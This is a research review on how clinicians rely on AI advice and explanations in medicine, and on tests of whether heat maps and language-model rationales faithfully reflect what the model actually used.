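Explanations have often improved either relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, but not both. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports that explanations affected relative AI reliance in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1 and 25% compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether its advice was right or wrong.

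*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, notes that little research has examined whether these measures are valid across different fields. The measures also require participants to give a first answer without AI. The veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues rarely changed an answer they had already recorded, so relative self-reliance may look better in an experiment than in a hospital where the AI's output appears alongside the scan.

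### An AI assistant that cites its sources

In August 2026, the group behind the melanoma study of 116 clinicians applied these measures to an AI that cites sources for its answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, at first alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

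Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of the 171 wrong answers they had given when CORA's advice was right, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. They kept 31 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. They could therefore distinguish right from wrong advice to some extent, but they gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA disagreed.

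The counts also show why accuracy alone is a poor test of appropriate reliance. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians who copied it every time would have been about 5 points more accurate than the actual physicians, despite accepting all its mistakes. Physicians who always recognised which of the two answers was right would have reached 94%.

Whether physicians changed their answers depended strongly on what they thought of the citations:

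| Physician's judgement | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers kept despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No citation supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, physicians followed 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

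The physicians' judgements of the citations were still useful. Final answers were correct 87.7% of the time when the physician saw support for CORA's answer and 65.5% of the time when she did not. CORA itself was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. Trusting a supported answer was sensible on average, since it corrected 93 answers and lost only 15 correct ones. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the danger comes from passages about the right disease or drug that lack the evidence needed to settle the question.

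Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show that citations caused false reliance. Everyone saw citations, and the researchers didn't vary their quality. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who found the answer convincing may have rated its citations generously. The 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%.

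### Earlier experiments with wrong predictions

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states took part in a randomised experiment with deliberately biased AI. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. Half also saw image-based explanations.

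Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. Explanations did little to repair the harm from the biased model:

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations didn't make the harm worse either. Their estimated effect on the biased cases was a gain of 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped modestly, but clinicians would still have done better without the biased AI.

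*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each judged AI findings on 80 chest X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time in each condition.

Accuracy averaged over all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong. On wrong advice, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. Yet 78% of participants ranked the AI with written explanations first or second of the four. They also thought the AI with heat maps was less accurate, although the same classifier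 made all the predictions.

Three radiologists rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. Correct information helped when the AI was right but could do harm when the AI was wrong. Participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with a wrong prediction when it came with a comparatively accurate written explanation than when it came with none. An explanation can therefore be mostly true and still lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

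The chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, published in 2024, also analysed right and wrong advice separately. Explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own X-ray had an advantage when the advice was right, with physicians about 93% accurate, compared with 85% when they saw prototypes. Greater deference could explain that gap as well as better judgement could. Chanda and colleagues cite imaging research in which heat maps made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses.

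### Lay people and physicians in dermatology

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them. All participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and some also saw one of three kinds of explanation. GPT-4V, an older vision-language model, wrote the text explanations.

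| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if the formats differed mainly in persuasiveness. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations added 4.8 points to the benefit of correct advice and 6.5 points to the harm of wrong advice. They had the best overall result only because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

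The written explanations applied the usual warning signs of melanoma to ambiguous features more often than they described features that weren't there, which was rare. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text wrongly matched the mole's symmetry, colour and border to the criteria for melanoma. Such a misleading explanation can seem plausible to someone without medical training.

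Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had six years' experience on average, on the harder task of naming the skin disease in each image. The AI was right on about 79% of the images, and its predictions raised the accuracy of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses from 11.5% to 33%. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

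The evidence for this protection is weaker than it seems, because the physicians had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. They saw roughly 380 wrong predictions. If they would have got 11.5% of those cases right on their own, wrong advice could have changed only about 44 correct answers to wrong ones. Lay people started at about 70% correct, so their accuracy could drop much more.

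A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they answered correctly only when the AI was right. But that definition also covers people who never changed their minds and couldn't diagnose the cases the AI got wrong. Relative self-reliance would separate them from people who abandoned a correct answer to follow the AI, because it counts only answers that were right to begin with.

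Physicians may also resist wrong advice better if they make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. When the physicians saw the output first, written explanations raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any format. This agrees with the anchoring found by Fogliato and colleagues.

The results for confidence also differed between physicians and lay people. Written explanations improved the physicians' accuracy less than any other format, though not significantly less than the prediction alone. Yet physicians had a better sense of when they were right with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy) than without AI (0.08). Among lay people, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

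### How accurate people believe the AI to be

In the working paper *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues estimated how much explanations inflate people's belief in the AI's accuracy. The participants were 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years, although the paper often calls them physicians. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the advice with or without an explanation, and paid them according to a proper scoring rule.

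Khanna and colleagues worked backwards from each change of mind. If a student gave the AI's diagnosis a probability of p before the advice and q after it, she acted as if the AI had an accuracy of μ, where

μ / (1 − μ) = ¼ × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The factor of ¼ comes from assuming that a mistaken AI is equally likely to name any of the four wrong diagnoses. A student who goes from 30% to 90% is treating the AI as 84% accurate. Its true accuracy is 73%, so she should have stopped at about 82%.

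The table shows the average believed accuracy and a certainty score. The score is the sum of the squared probabilities and runs from 0.2 for complete uncertainty to 1 for certainty.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Believed accuracy without an explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Believed accuracy with an explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| Certainty without an explanation | 0.890 | 0.840 |
| Certainty with an explanation | 0.922 | 0.886 |

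Explanations raised the believed accuracy by about 4 points when the AI was right and 3 points when it was wrong. They also made the students more certain in both cases, slightly more so when the AI was wrong. Both increases in certainty would have counted as successes on an uncertainty reduction score.

The main result in the paper's abstract is that students treated the explained AI as 15 points more accurate than it was. That figure covers only cases where the AI was right, and the gap was already 11 points without an explanation. The formula also attributes any change in a student's judgement entirely to the AI's advice, so a student who changed her mind because she reread the case would seem to trust the AI too much. Both groups had the same chance to reread, so the difference between them is more reliable than either group's figure alone.

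Explanations did the most harm to students who started with the right diagnosis. When these students received wrong advice, the probability they gave to the correct diagnosis fell from about 80% to 36% without an explanation, and to 21% with one. The paper's figures for all students are inconsistent. The main table shows that explanations improved accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and reduced it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, but the abstract gives 4.3 and 4.6 points.

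### Empty, borrowed and opposing explanations

Tests with wrong advice show whether an explanation helps people tell correct advice from wrong advice, but not which part of the explanation affects them. Researchers can investigate that by replacing the real explanation with a control.

An empty or placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. An example is "The system predicts pneumonia because the image matches its pattern for pneumonia." If it raises confidence as much as the real explanation does, the content of the real one probably contributed little. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite evidence that explanations can increase trust even when their content is random. Chanda and colleagues cite a similar finding that citations raised lay people's trust in a language model's answers even when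 researchers had picked them at random. Both findings concern self-reported trust, not whether clinicians changed a diagnosis.

Lack and colleagues would discourage people from asking AI models for reasons at all. That may go too far, because step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain in the trial with 101 radiologists. But the trial had no placebo explanation, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from the content of the reasoning.

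A placebo is usually shorter and vaguer than a real explanation, so it may be less persuasive for that reason alone. An explanation borrowed from another patient with the same predicted disease keeps the length and style but removes the connection to the case. If clinicians respond to it as they do to the real one, they aren't checking it against the patient. The two patients must be similar enough that a wrong age or sex doesn't reveal the swap. The study also needs a group that sees no explanation. Otherwise, a difference in responses to the real and borrowed explanations could mean that the real one helped or that the borrowed one did harm.

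Researchers can also have a language model argue for the opposite answer. Half the clinicians read an argument that a patient has pneumonia, and the other half read an argument that the same patient doesn't. Suppose the patient has pneumonia. If the argument for it raises the average estimate of its probability by 20 points and the argument against it lowers the estimate by 18, clinicians are responding mostly to the rhetoric and only slightly to the evidence.

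Opposing arguments also solve a problem with comparing right and wrong predictions, which is that the cases an AI gets wrong may be harder for people too. Xu and colleagues found that their AI performed poorly on cases with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image. Clinicians might follow wrong advice in such cases because the patient is puzzling, regardless of the explanation. When the same patient appears with both arguments, the case is equally difficult with either one.

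Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment for citations. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or are merely on the same topic, or with no passages. This would show whether the appearance of support causes physicians to defer, which their own study could not show.

### How often the AI should be wrong

Critics can object that these experiments exaggerate the danger, because the AI makes more mistakes in them than it would in a hospital. In the experiment with biased AI, half the AI predictions came from the biased model. Kayser and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 70% to produce enough mistakes to study without making the AI look too unreliable.

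The objection is right about averages. If explanations add G points of accuracy when the AI is right and cost L points when it is wrong, and the AI is right in a share a of cases, their net effect is

aG − (1 − a)L

For the lay people in the dermatology study, written explanations had a G of 4.8 and an L of 6.5 compared with the prediction alone. With an AI that is right 83% of the time, this gives a net gain of about 2.9 points. At 95% accuracy the net gain would be 4.2 points, and at 50% there would be a net loss of 0.9. If researchers report G and L separately, a hospital can do this calculation with the accuracy of its own system.

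But making mistakes rarer doesn't reduce the harm to a patient whose case the AI gets wrong, and may increase it. People who catch an AI making several mistakes in an hour are likely to become suspicious, whereas a doctor who has seen it get 200 cases right in a row has less reason to check the next one. Experiments with frequent mistakes could therefore overestimate how well clinicians resist wrong advice in practice.

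Realistic error rates also make studies much less informative. Chanda and colleagues didn't plant any errors, and their 736 decisions included only 48 in which a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. If CORA had been wrong in 2.5% of decisions instead of 12.5%, there would have been only about ten such decisions.

Xu and colleagues made a reasonable compromise in their study of lay participants. They used the model's real outputs but chose the images so that everyone saw exactly two mistakes in 12, close to the model's actual error rate. With a more accurate model, researchers could show clinicians its real mistakes more often than they would normally see them. To check whether this frequency affects the results, they could show one group of clinicians many mistakes and another group few, and compare how often each group resists the same wrong prediction.

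## Whether expert scores track what the model did

An explanation can help clinicians judge an AI's advice and still misrepresent how the model reached it, so tests that include wrong advice can't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Expert scores can't show this either if the experts see only the explanation. Suppose two models both put the chance of a collapsed lung at 90% on the same X-ray. One relies on the edge of the lung and the other on a chest drain, but the software shows the same heat map for both, with the edge of the lung highlighted. A radiologist has no reason to score the two maps differently, although only the first model's map is faithful.

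Many scores that sound like checks on the model actually compare the explanation with medical knowledge. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), six neurosurgeons rated "how closely the highlighted areas of the heatmap match with your clinical judgment", which the paper rightly calls plausibility. Brankovic and colleagues define the "correctness" item in the CLIX-M checklist as a match with the right answer or with clinical causes. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of medical imaging, reports that Grad-CAM++ heatmaps overlapped with radiologists' markings of lung nodules by 73%, compared with 41% for standard Grad-CAM. If a model relied on something outside the nodule, the heatmap with less overlap could more faithfully show what the model used.

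### Tests that change the input

Researchers can test faithfulness without raters by changing something the explanation cites and seeing whether the prediction moves. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for language models, describes the two most common measures:

comprehensiveness = prediction from the full input − prediction without the cited parts

sufficiency = prediction from the full input − prediction from the cited parts alone

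Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and gives pneumonia a probability of 90%, and the explanation cites "fever" and "crackles in the left lung". Deleting those phrases lowers the probability to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 50 points. Keeping only those phrases lowers it to 85%, so sufficiency is 5 points. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, as this one does. If deleting the phrases had raised the probability, comprehensiveness would have been negative, a bad sign.

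The same approach works for scans, where software blanks out the highlighted region. But a scan with a black square in it is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the prediction may change because of the square itself rather than what it covers. Researchers can compare the result with the effect of blanking out a random region of the same size.

Kamalov found a related problem when he withheld tests from his dementia model. The model needs a value for every test, so the software fills the gaps, for example with the average from the training data. A faithful explanation would give no credit to a test the patient never had. Across five ways of handling the gaps, the explanations gave 12% to 23% of the credit to missing tests, and 28% to 45% when four tests were missing. Spinal fluid is a sensible thing to consider in dementia, so a clinician couldn't discover this problem by judging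 whether the explanation made medical sense.

Kamalov's results also show how much a faithfulness score can depend on technical choices. When he replaced missing test results with averages and measured each contribution against an average patient, missing tests necessarily got zero credit because the replacement and reference values were the same. When he used a sample of real patients as the reference instead, the same method gave missing tests 17.8% of the credit.

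Different tests can therefore disagree about the same explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" for this reason. Researchers can get a firmer answer by building a task where they know which features the model has to use, which they rarely know for real diagnoses. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) did this with about 45,000 brain MRIs in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, and Grad-CAM failed to locate those features.

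### Expert scores in rectal cancer

Expert scores could be useful even if they don't measure faithfulness. If predictions with well-rated explanations were right more often, a physician could use her opinion of an explanation to decide whether to trust the prediction. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model that predicts whether rectal cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in the pelvis. The model used an MRI scan and 18 clinical items, such as tumour size and blood markers. The reference standard was laboratory results from surgery.

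The explanations were attention maps, which estimate how much weight the model gave to each part of the scan and each clinical item. A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist, each with more than ten years' experience, agreed on a score for each scan without knowing the laboratory results. They gave a 1 if the attention was mainly on the lymph node area, a 2 if another area had a similar amount, and a 3 if another area had more. Of the 100 test patients, 18 got a 1, 44 got a 2 and 38 got a 3.

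The experts agreed on one ranking of the 18 clinical items by relevance. The researchers then calculated how closely the model's ranking for each patient matched it. The average correlation was only 0.11.

Neither score was related to whether the model was right. The correlation with correct predictions was 0.03 for the images and −0.03 for the clinical items. (Since 1 is the best image score, a useful score would have had a clearly negative correlation.)

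The researchers also checked whether the experts' scores could improve an estimate of model uncertainty. They ran the model on 100 randomly shifted or flipped versions of each scan and measured how much its predictions varied. They used data from 60 other patients to fit two formulas for the chance that a prediction was wrong. One used only the variation in the predictions, and the other also used the two expert scores.

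On the test patients, the uncertainty estimate correlated at −0.30 with correct predictions when it used the variation alone, and at −0.28 when it included the experts' scores. The estimate without the scores also sorted patients better. Among the 20 patients it rated most certain, the model ranked a patient with cancer in the lymph nodes above one without it 97% of the time, compared with 68% among all 100 patients. With the experts' scores included, that figure was at most 79% in any group the researchers examined.

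This result is evidence against treating a sensible-looking map as a sign of a reliable prediction. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) proposes that AI systems show clinicians calibrated confidence scores and warnings about unusual patients instead of static explanations. The rectal cancer study fits that proposal, since a simple measure of how much the predictions varied was more informative than three specialists' views of the maps.

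But the study is too small to rule out a weak link. With 100 patients, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value from about −0.17 to 0.23. The formulas were based on 60 patients, and the predictions were wrong for only 18 of them. With so little data, adding two inputs to a formula can make it worse even if the inputs carry some information. The study also covered only one hospital, one model and one type of explanation.

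The model was weak. It was right for 60 of the 100 test patients, and predicting "no spread" for everyone would have been right for 57. Good maps may be more informative with a better model. The reference standard was also incomplete. Surgeons hadn't removed the lymph nodes at the side of the pelvis in 46 of the test patients, and the researchers counted those nodes as free of cancer.

The maps that the experts scored also explained a slightly different calculation from the one whose result the researchers checked. The final prediction was the highest of the 100 outputs from the shifted and flipped scans, while the map came from a single centred version.

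Kobayashi and colleagues call an explanation good only if it agrees with physicians' understanding and this agreement reduces model uncertainty. That standard is separate from faithfulness. Small metastases may not show up on an MRI, so a model can base its prediction on the right region and still be wrong. Experts would approve of a faithful map of that prediction, but it would give them no information about the error. The researchers didn't ask the experts how sure they were about any patient, so the study doesn't measure clinician uncertainty either.

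### Evidence that language models cite and evidence they use

Written rationales are easier to test than maps, because they name specific facts that researchers can remove. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model chose an answer and listed the key concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as causal if removing it changed the answer, and only 23.3% of the cited concepts met this criterion.

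They then compared this score with three signs that people often take as evidence of sound reasoning:

- **Accuracy.** Removing a cited concept changed 21.2% of correct answers and 39.8% of incorrect ones.
- **Consistency.** The more often a model repeated the same answer, the less often removing a concept changed it (correlation −0.47).
- **Consensus.** Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts.

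Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy, consistency and consensus are misleading indicators of faithfulness, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that none of the three guarantees it. An easy case often has several clues pointing to the same diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses a heart attack from chest pain, an abnormal ECG and a blood test would give the same diagnosis without one of them, even though she used all three. A test that removes one clue at a time would therefore make her reasoning look unfaithful. It would also give correct, consistent answers the worst scores, since those tend to come from the cases with the most evidence. The researchers list leftover clues among the limitations of their test.

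The test can also err in the other direction, because a model may change its answer for no good reason. If a model gives its usual answer 70% of the time and one alternative otherwise, two attempts at the same question will disagree 42% of the time. The score makes no allowance for that. In a separate test, the researchers reworded the questions and kept all the clinical details, which allows a rough comparison:

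| Model | Answers changed after removing a cited concept | Answers changed after rewording the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed at least as many answers as removing supposedly important evidence. Rewording affects the whole question, so it isn't a perfect control, but the comparison suggests that some of the 23.3% is noise. In the paper's worked example, a model diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome in a newborn, but two of the three "causal" concepts were DiGeorge syndrome itself and low parathyroid function, which are conclusions rather than facts about the baby.

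The finding about consensus is even weaker, because the same model's lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13% when it answered the same question repeatedly. The 8.8% overlap between different models is therefore not evidence that they reason differently. Most of the six models are also small or old, so the percentages may not apply to the best current models.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured causal influence more carefully. They had a second language model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question so that one of them could no longer be determined. They collected 50 answers to each version and compared the two sets:

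causal effect of a concept = KL divergence between the answers with the concept removed and the original answers

For example, if a model chooses the first of two options 90% of the time, and 60% of the time after the change, the divergence is about 0.31 nats. The researchers also measured the rate at which the model's explanations presented each concept as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between the causal effects and these rates. It is high if the explanations tend to cite concepts with larger effects more often.

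Unlike removing concepts and asking once, this method can detect a shift in the answers even when the most common answer stays the same, and it covers concepts that the explanation left out. It still needs many answers, so the researchers used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts across questions.

They tested three models on 30 medical exam questions:

| Model | Faithfulness score | 90% credible interval |
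|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which are now old. One question shows how an expert could miss a mismatch between Claude's explanations and what influenced its answers. A 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, says she is fat and refuses hospital meals, and the task is to identify the best long-term treatment. Claude's explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had causal effects of 0.07 and 0.10. They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, 0.32.

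A psychiatrist reading those explanations would probably find them reasonable, since both cited facts fit an eating disorder. She could not tell from the text that another fact mattered more. Matton and colleagues admit that their method can fail when concepts are related, and that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in rewriting the questions. Better experiments can reduce these problems, but a more experienced psychiatrist would still have only the text to judge from.

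Researchers can also edit the reasoning instead of the question. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted steps from a model's written reasoning one at a time and counted a step as causal only if removing it changed the answer. The review identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in the scoring guides used to grade clinical reasoning, so a model can get full marks for reasoning that had no effect on its answer.

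### Stability as a stand-in for expert judgement

Experts are expensive, so researchers have looked for metrics that software can calculate instead. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026), published in *Medical Image Analysis* in June, compared seven such metrics on eight kinds of heat map for brain MRIs. It checked them against radiologists' assessments and two sources of anatomical evidence, including where brain tissue volume differs between people. Many widely used metrics had almost no correlation with this clinical evidence. Only robustness did consistently well. It measures how similar the explanations remain when researchers retrain the model from a different random starting point.

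A metric chosen because it agrees with experts is limited by their judgement. Suppose a model detects dementia partly from blurring, because patients with dementia move more in the scanner. A faithful map would highlight the blur, but radiologists would rate it poorly and the anatomical evidence would count against it. A metric that scored this map highly would correlate poorly with clinical relevance and might be dropped, even though it measured faithfulness correctly. If the radiologists share a mistaken belief about where a disease appears, a metric chosen to match their judgements will also favour maps that repeat the mistake.

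Stability also doesn't show that an explanation reflects what the model did. Software that ignored the model and always highlighted the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, would be perfectly stable, and experts would probably like its maps. A faithful method might be less stable, because two models trained from different starting points can make similar predictions from different features. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier experiment by Eitel and Ritter, who trained the same model ten times and judged explanation methods by how consistent their maps were. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) requires stability only when retraining barely changes the model's behaviour. This only partly answers the objection, since behaviour can stay the same while the features behind it change.

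"Robustness" also covers different tests that can give opposite results. Eitel and Ritter found that layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, two ways of tracing an output back to the image, were the most consistent across retrainings of the model. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* reports that the same two methods were the most vulnerable to noise in the image, and that their maps changed by more than 40% after minor alterations.

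The robustness metric can still help clinicians spot heat maps that change whenever engineers retrain the model, but *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that 62 of 75 studies did not evaluate robustness.

### Scoring explanations from a scrambled model

A more direct test is to change the model and see whether the expert scores change. Engineers already use a similar check that doesn't involve experts. *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (2024) describes comparing a trained model's explanations with those from an untrained copy whose internal settings are random. If the two sets look alike, the explanations can't depend on anything the model learned. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* reports that several explanation methods have failed checks of this type.

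Researchers could extend the check to expert scores. For each patient, they would produce one heat map from the trained model and another from a scrambled copy, and show each map with the trained model's prediction. Experts would score all the maps in random order without knowing which model produced them. If the trained model's maps averaged 3.6 out of 5 and the scrambled copy's averaged 3.5, the scores would reflect what the explanation method tends to draw, or what the experts expect to see, and hardly anything the model had learned.

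Experts could also see each pair side by side and pick the real map. Someone guessing on 100 pairs would get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so getting 75 right would be clear evidence that the expert could tell the maps apart.

The check is more informative when experts fail it than when they pass. A fully scrambled model may produce speckled maps, which experts could reject just by recognising noise. Researchers can make the check harder by scrambling only part of the model, or by training a copy on the same scans with the diagnoses shuffled. Even then, higher scores for the real maps would show only that the scores depend on training in some way. Experts might prefer the real maps because they cover the lesion, whether or not the model used the lesion to reach its diagnosis.

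A stricter version would use two working models, one deliberately trained to rely on chest drains. Experts would score two maps for each model, one highlighting the drain and the other the lung. If they preferred the lung map for both models, their scores for the drain-trained model would be wrong in a predictable direction.

For written rationales, researchers could give the first model's answer to a different language model and ask it to write the reasons. That model took no part in the original decision, so its reasons would resemble the real ones only through luck or shared training. If experts scored its rationales as highly as the originals, the scores couldn't be evidence of how the first model reached its answer. This check is about what the scores mean, whereas the empty and borrowed explanations in tests with wrong advice are used to measure the effect on clinicians' decisions.

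The rectal cancer study would have been a good place to test expert scores against maps from a scrambled model. Its experts gave 62 of 100 test scans a 1 or a 2, but without that comparison, we can't tell how many would have received those scores with an untrained model's maps.

### Unfaithful rationales that could still help

Some people would say that faithfulness matters less than this effort implies. When a doctor reads a colleague's letter recommending a biopsy, she checks the scan to see whether the nodule has the location and irregular edge described in the letter. She doesn't ask whether the letter records how the colleague reached the recommendation. An AI's rationale could help her in the same way. If its claims about the patient are true and she can check them, they are evidence about the patient, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

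I think the argument is right about individual claims but too optimistic about whole rationales. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants were more likely to accept a wrong prediction when the written explanation was comparatively accurate. A rationale can contain only true statements and still omit the finding that points to a different disease. A safe rationale would also have to include the evidence against the AI's answer, and the clinician would need the time and data to check it.

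Checking the claims also can't tell the radiologist how the model will behave with other patients. Suppose the model that relies on chest drains correctly diagnoses a collapsed lung, and the rationale accurately describes the edge of the lung. The radiologist checks the edge and treats the patient correctly. But she hasn't learned that the model relies on the drain, and she may trust it more when the next image shows a drain beside a lung that has re-expanded. She may notice that the edge described in the next rationale isn't there if she checks it as carefully, but if she has stopped checking because the last 50 were right, only a faithful explanation could have warned her about the drain.

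A claim about the model itself is true only if it is faithful to the model. Kamalov's narratives included claims about whether a missing test would change the prediction, which are useful to a physician deciding whether to order a lumbar puncture. Under the three prompting methods that didn't verify claims, these were right in only 27% to 41% of cases. When software checked each claim against the model and sent the wrong ones back for revision, accuracy rose to 69% for the freely downloadable language models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. Physicians can use a scan to check a claim that the hippocampus has shrunk, but not a claim that a spinal fluid result would move the model's prediction by ten points.
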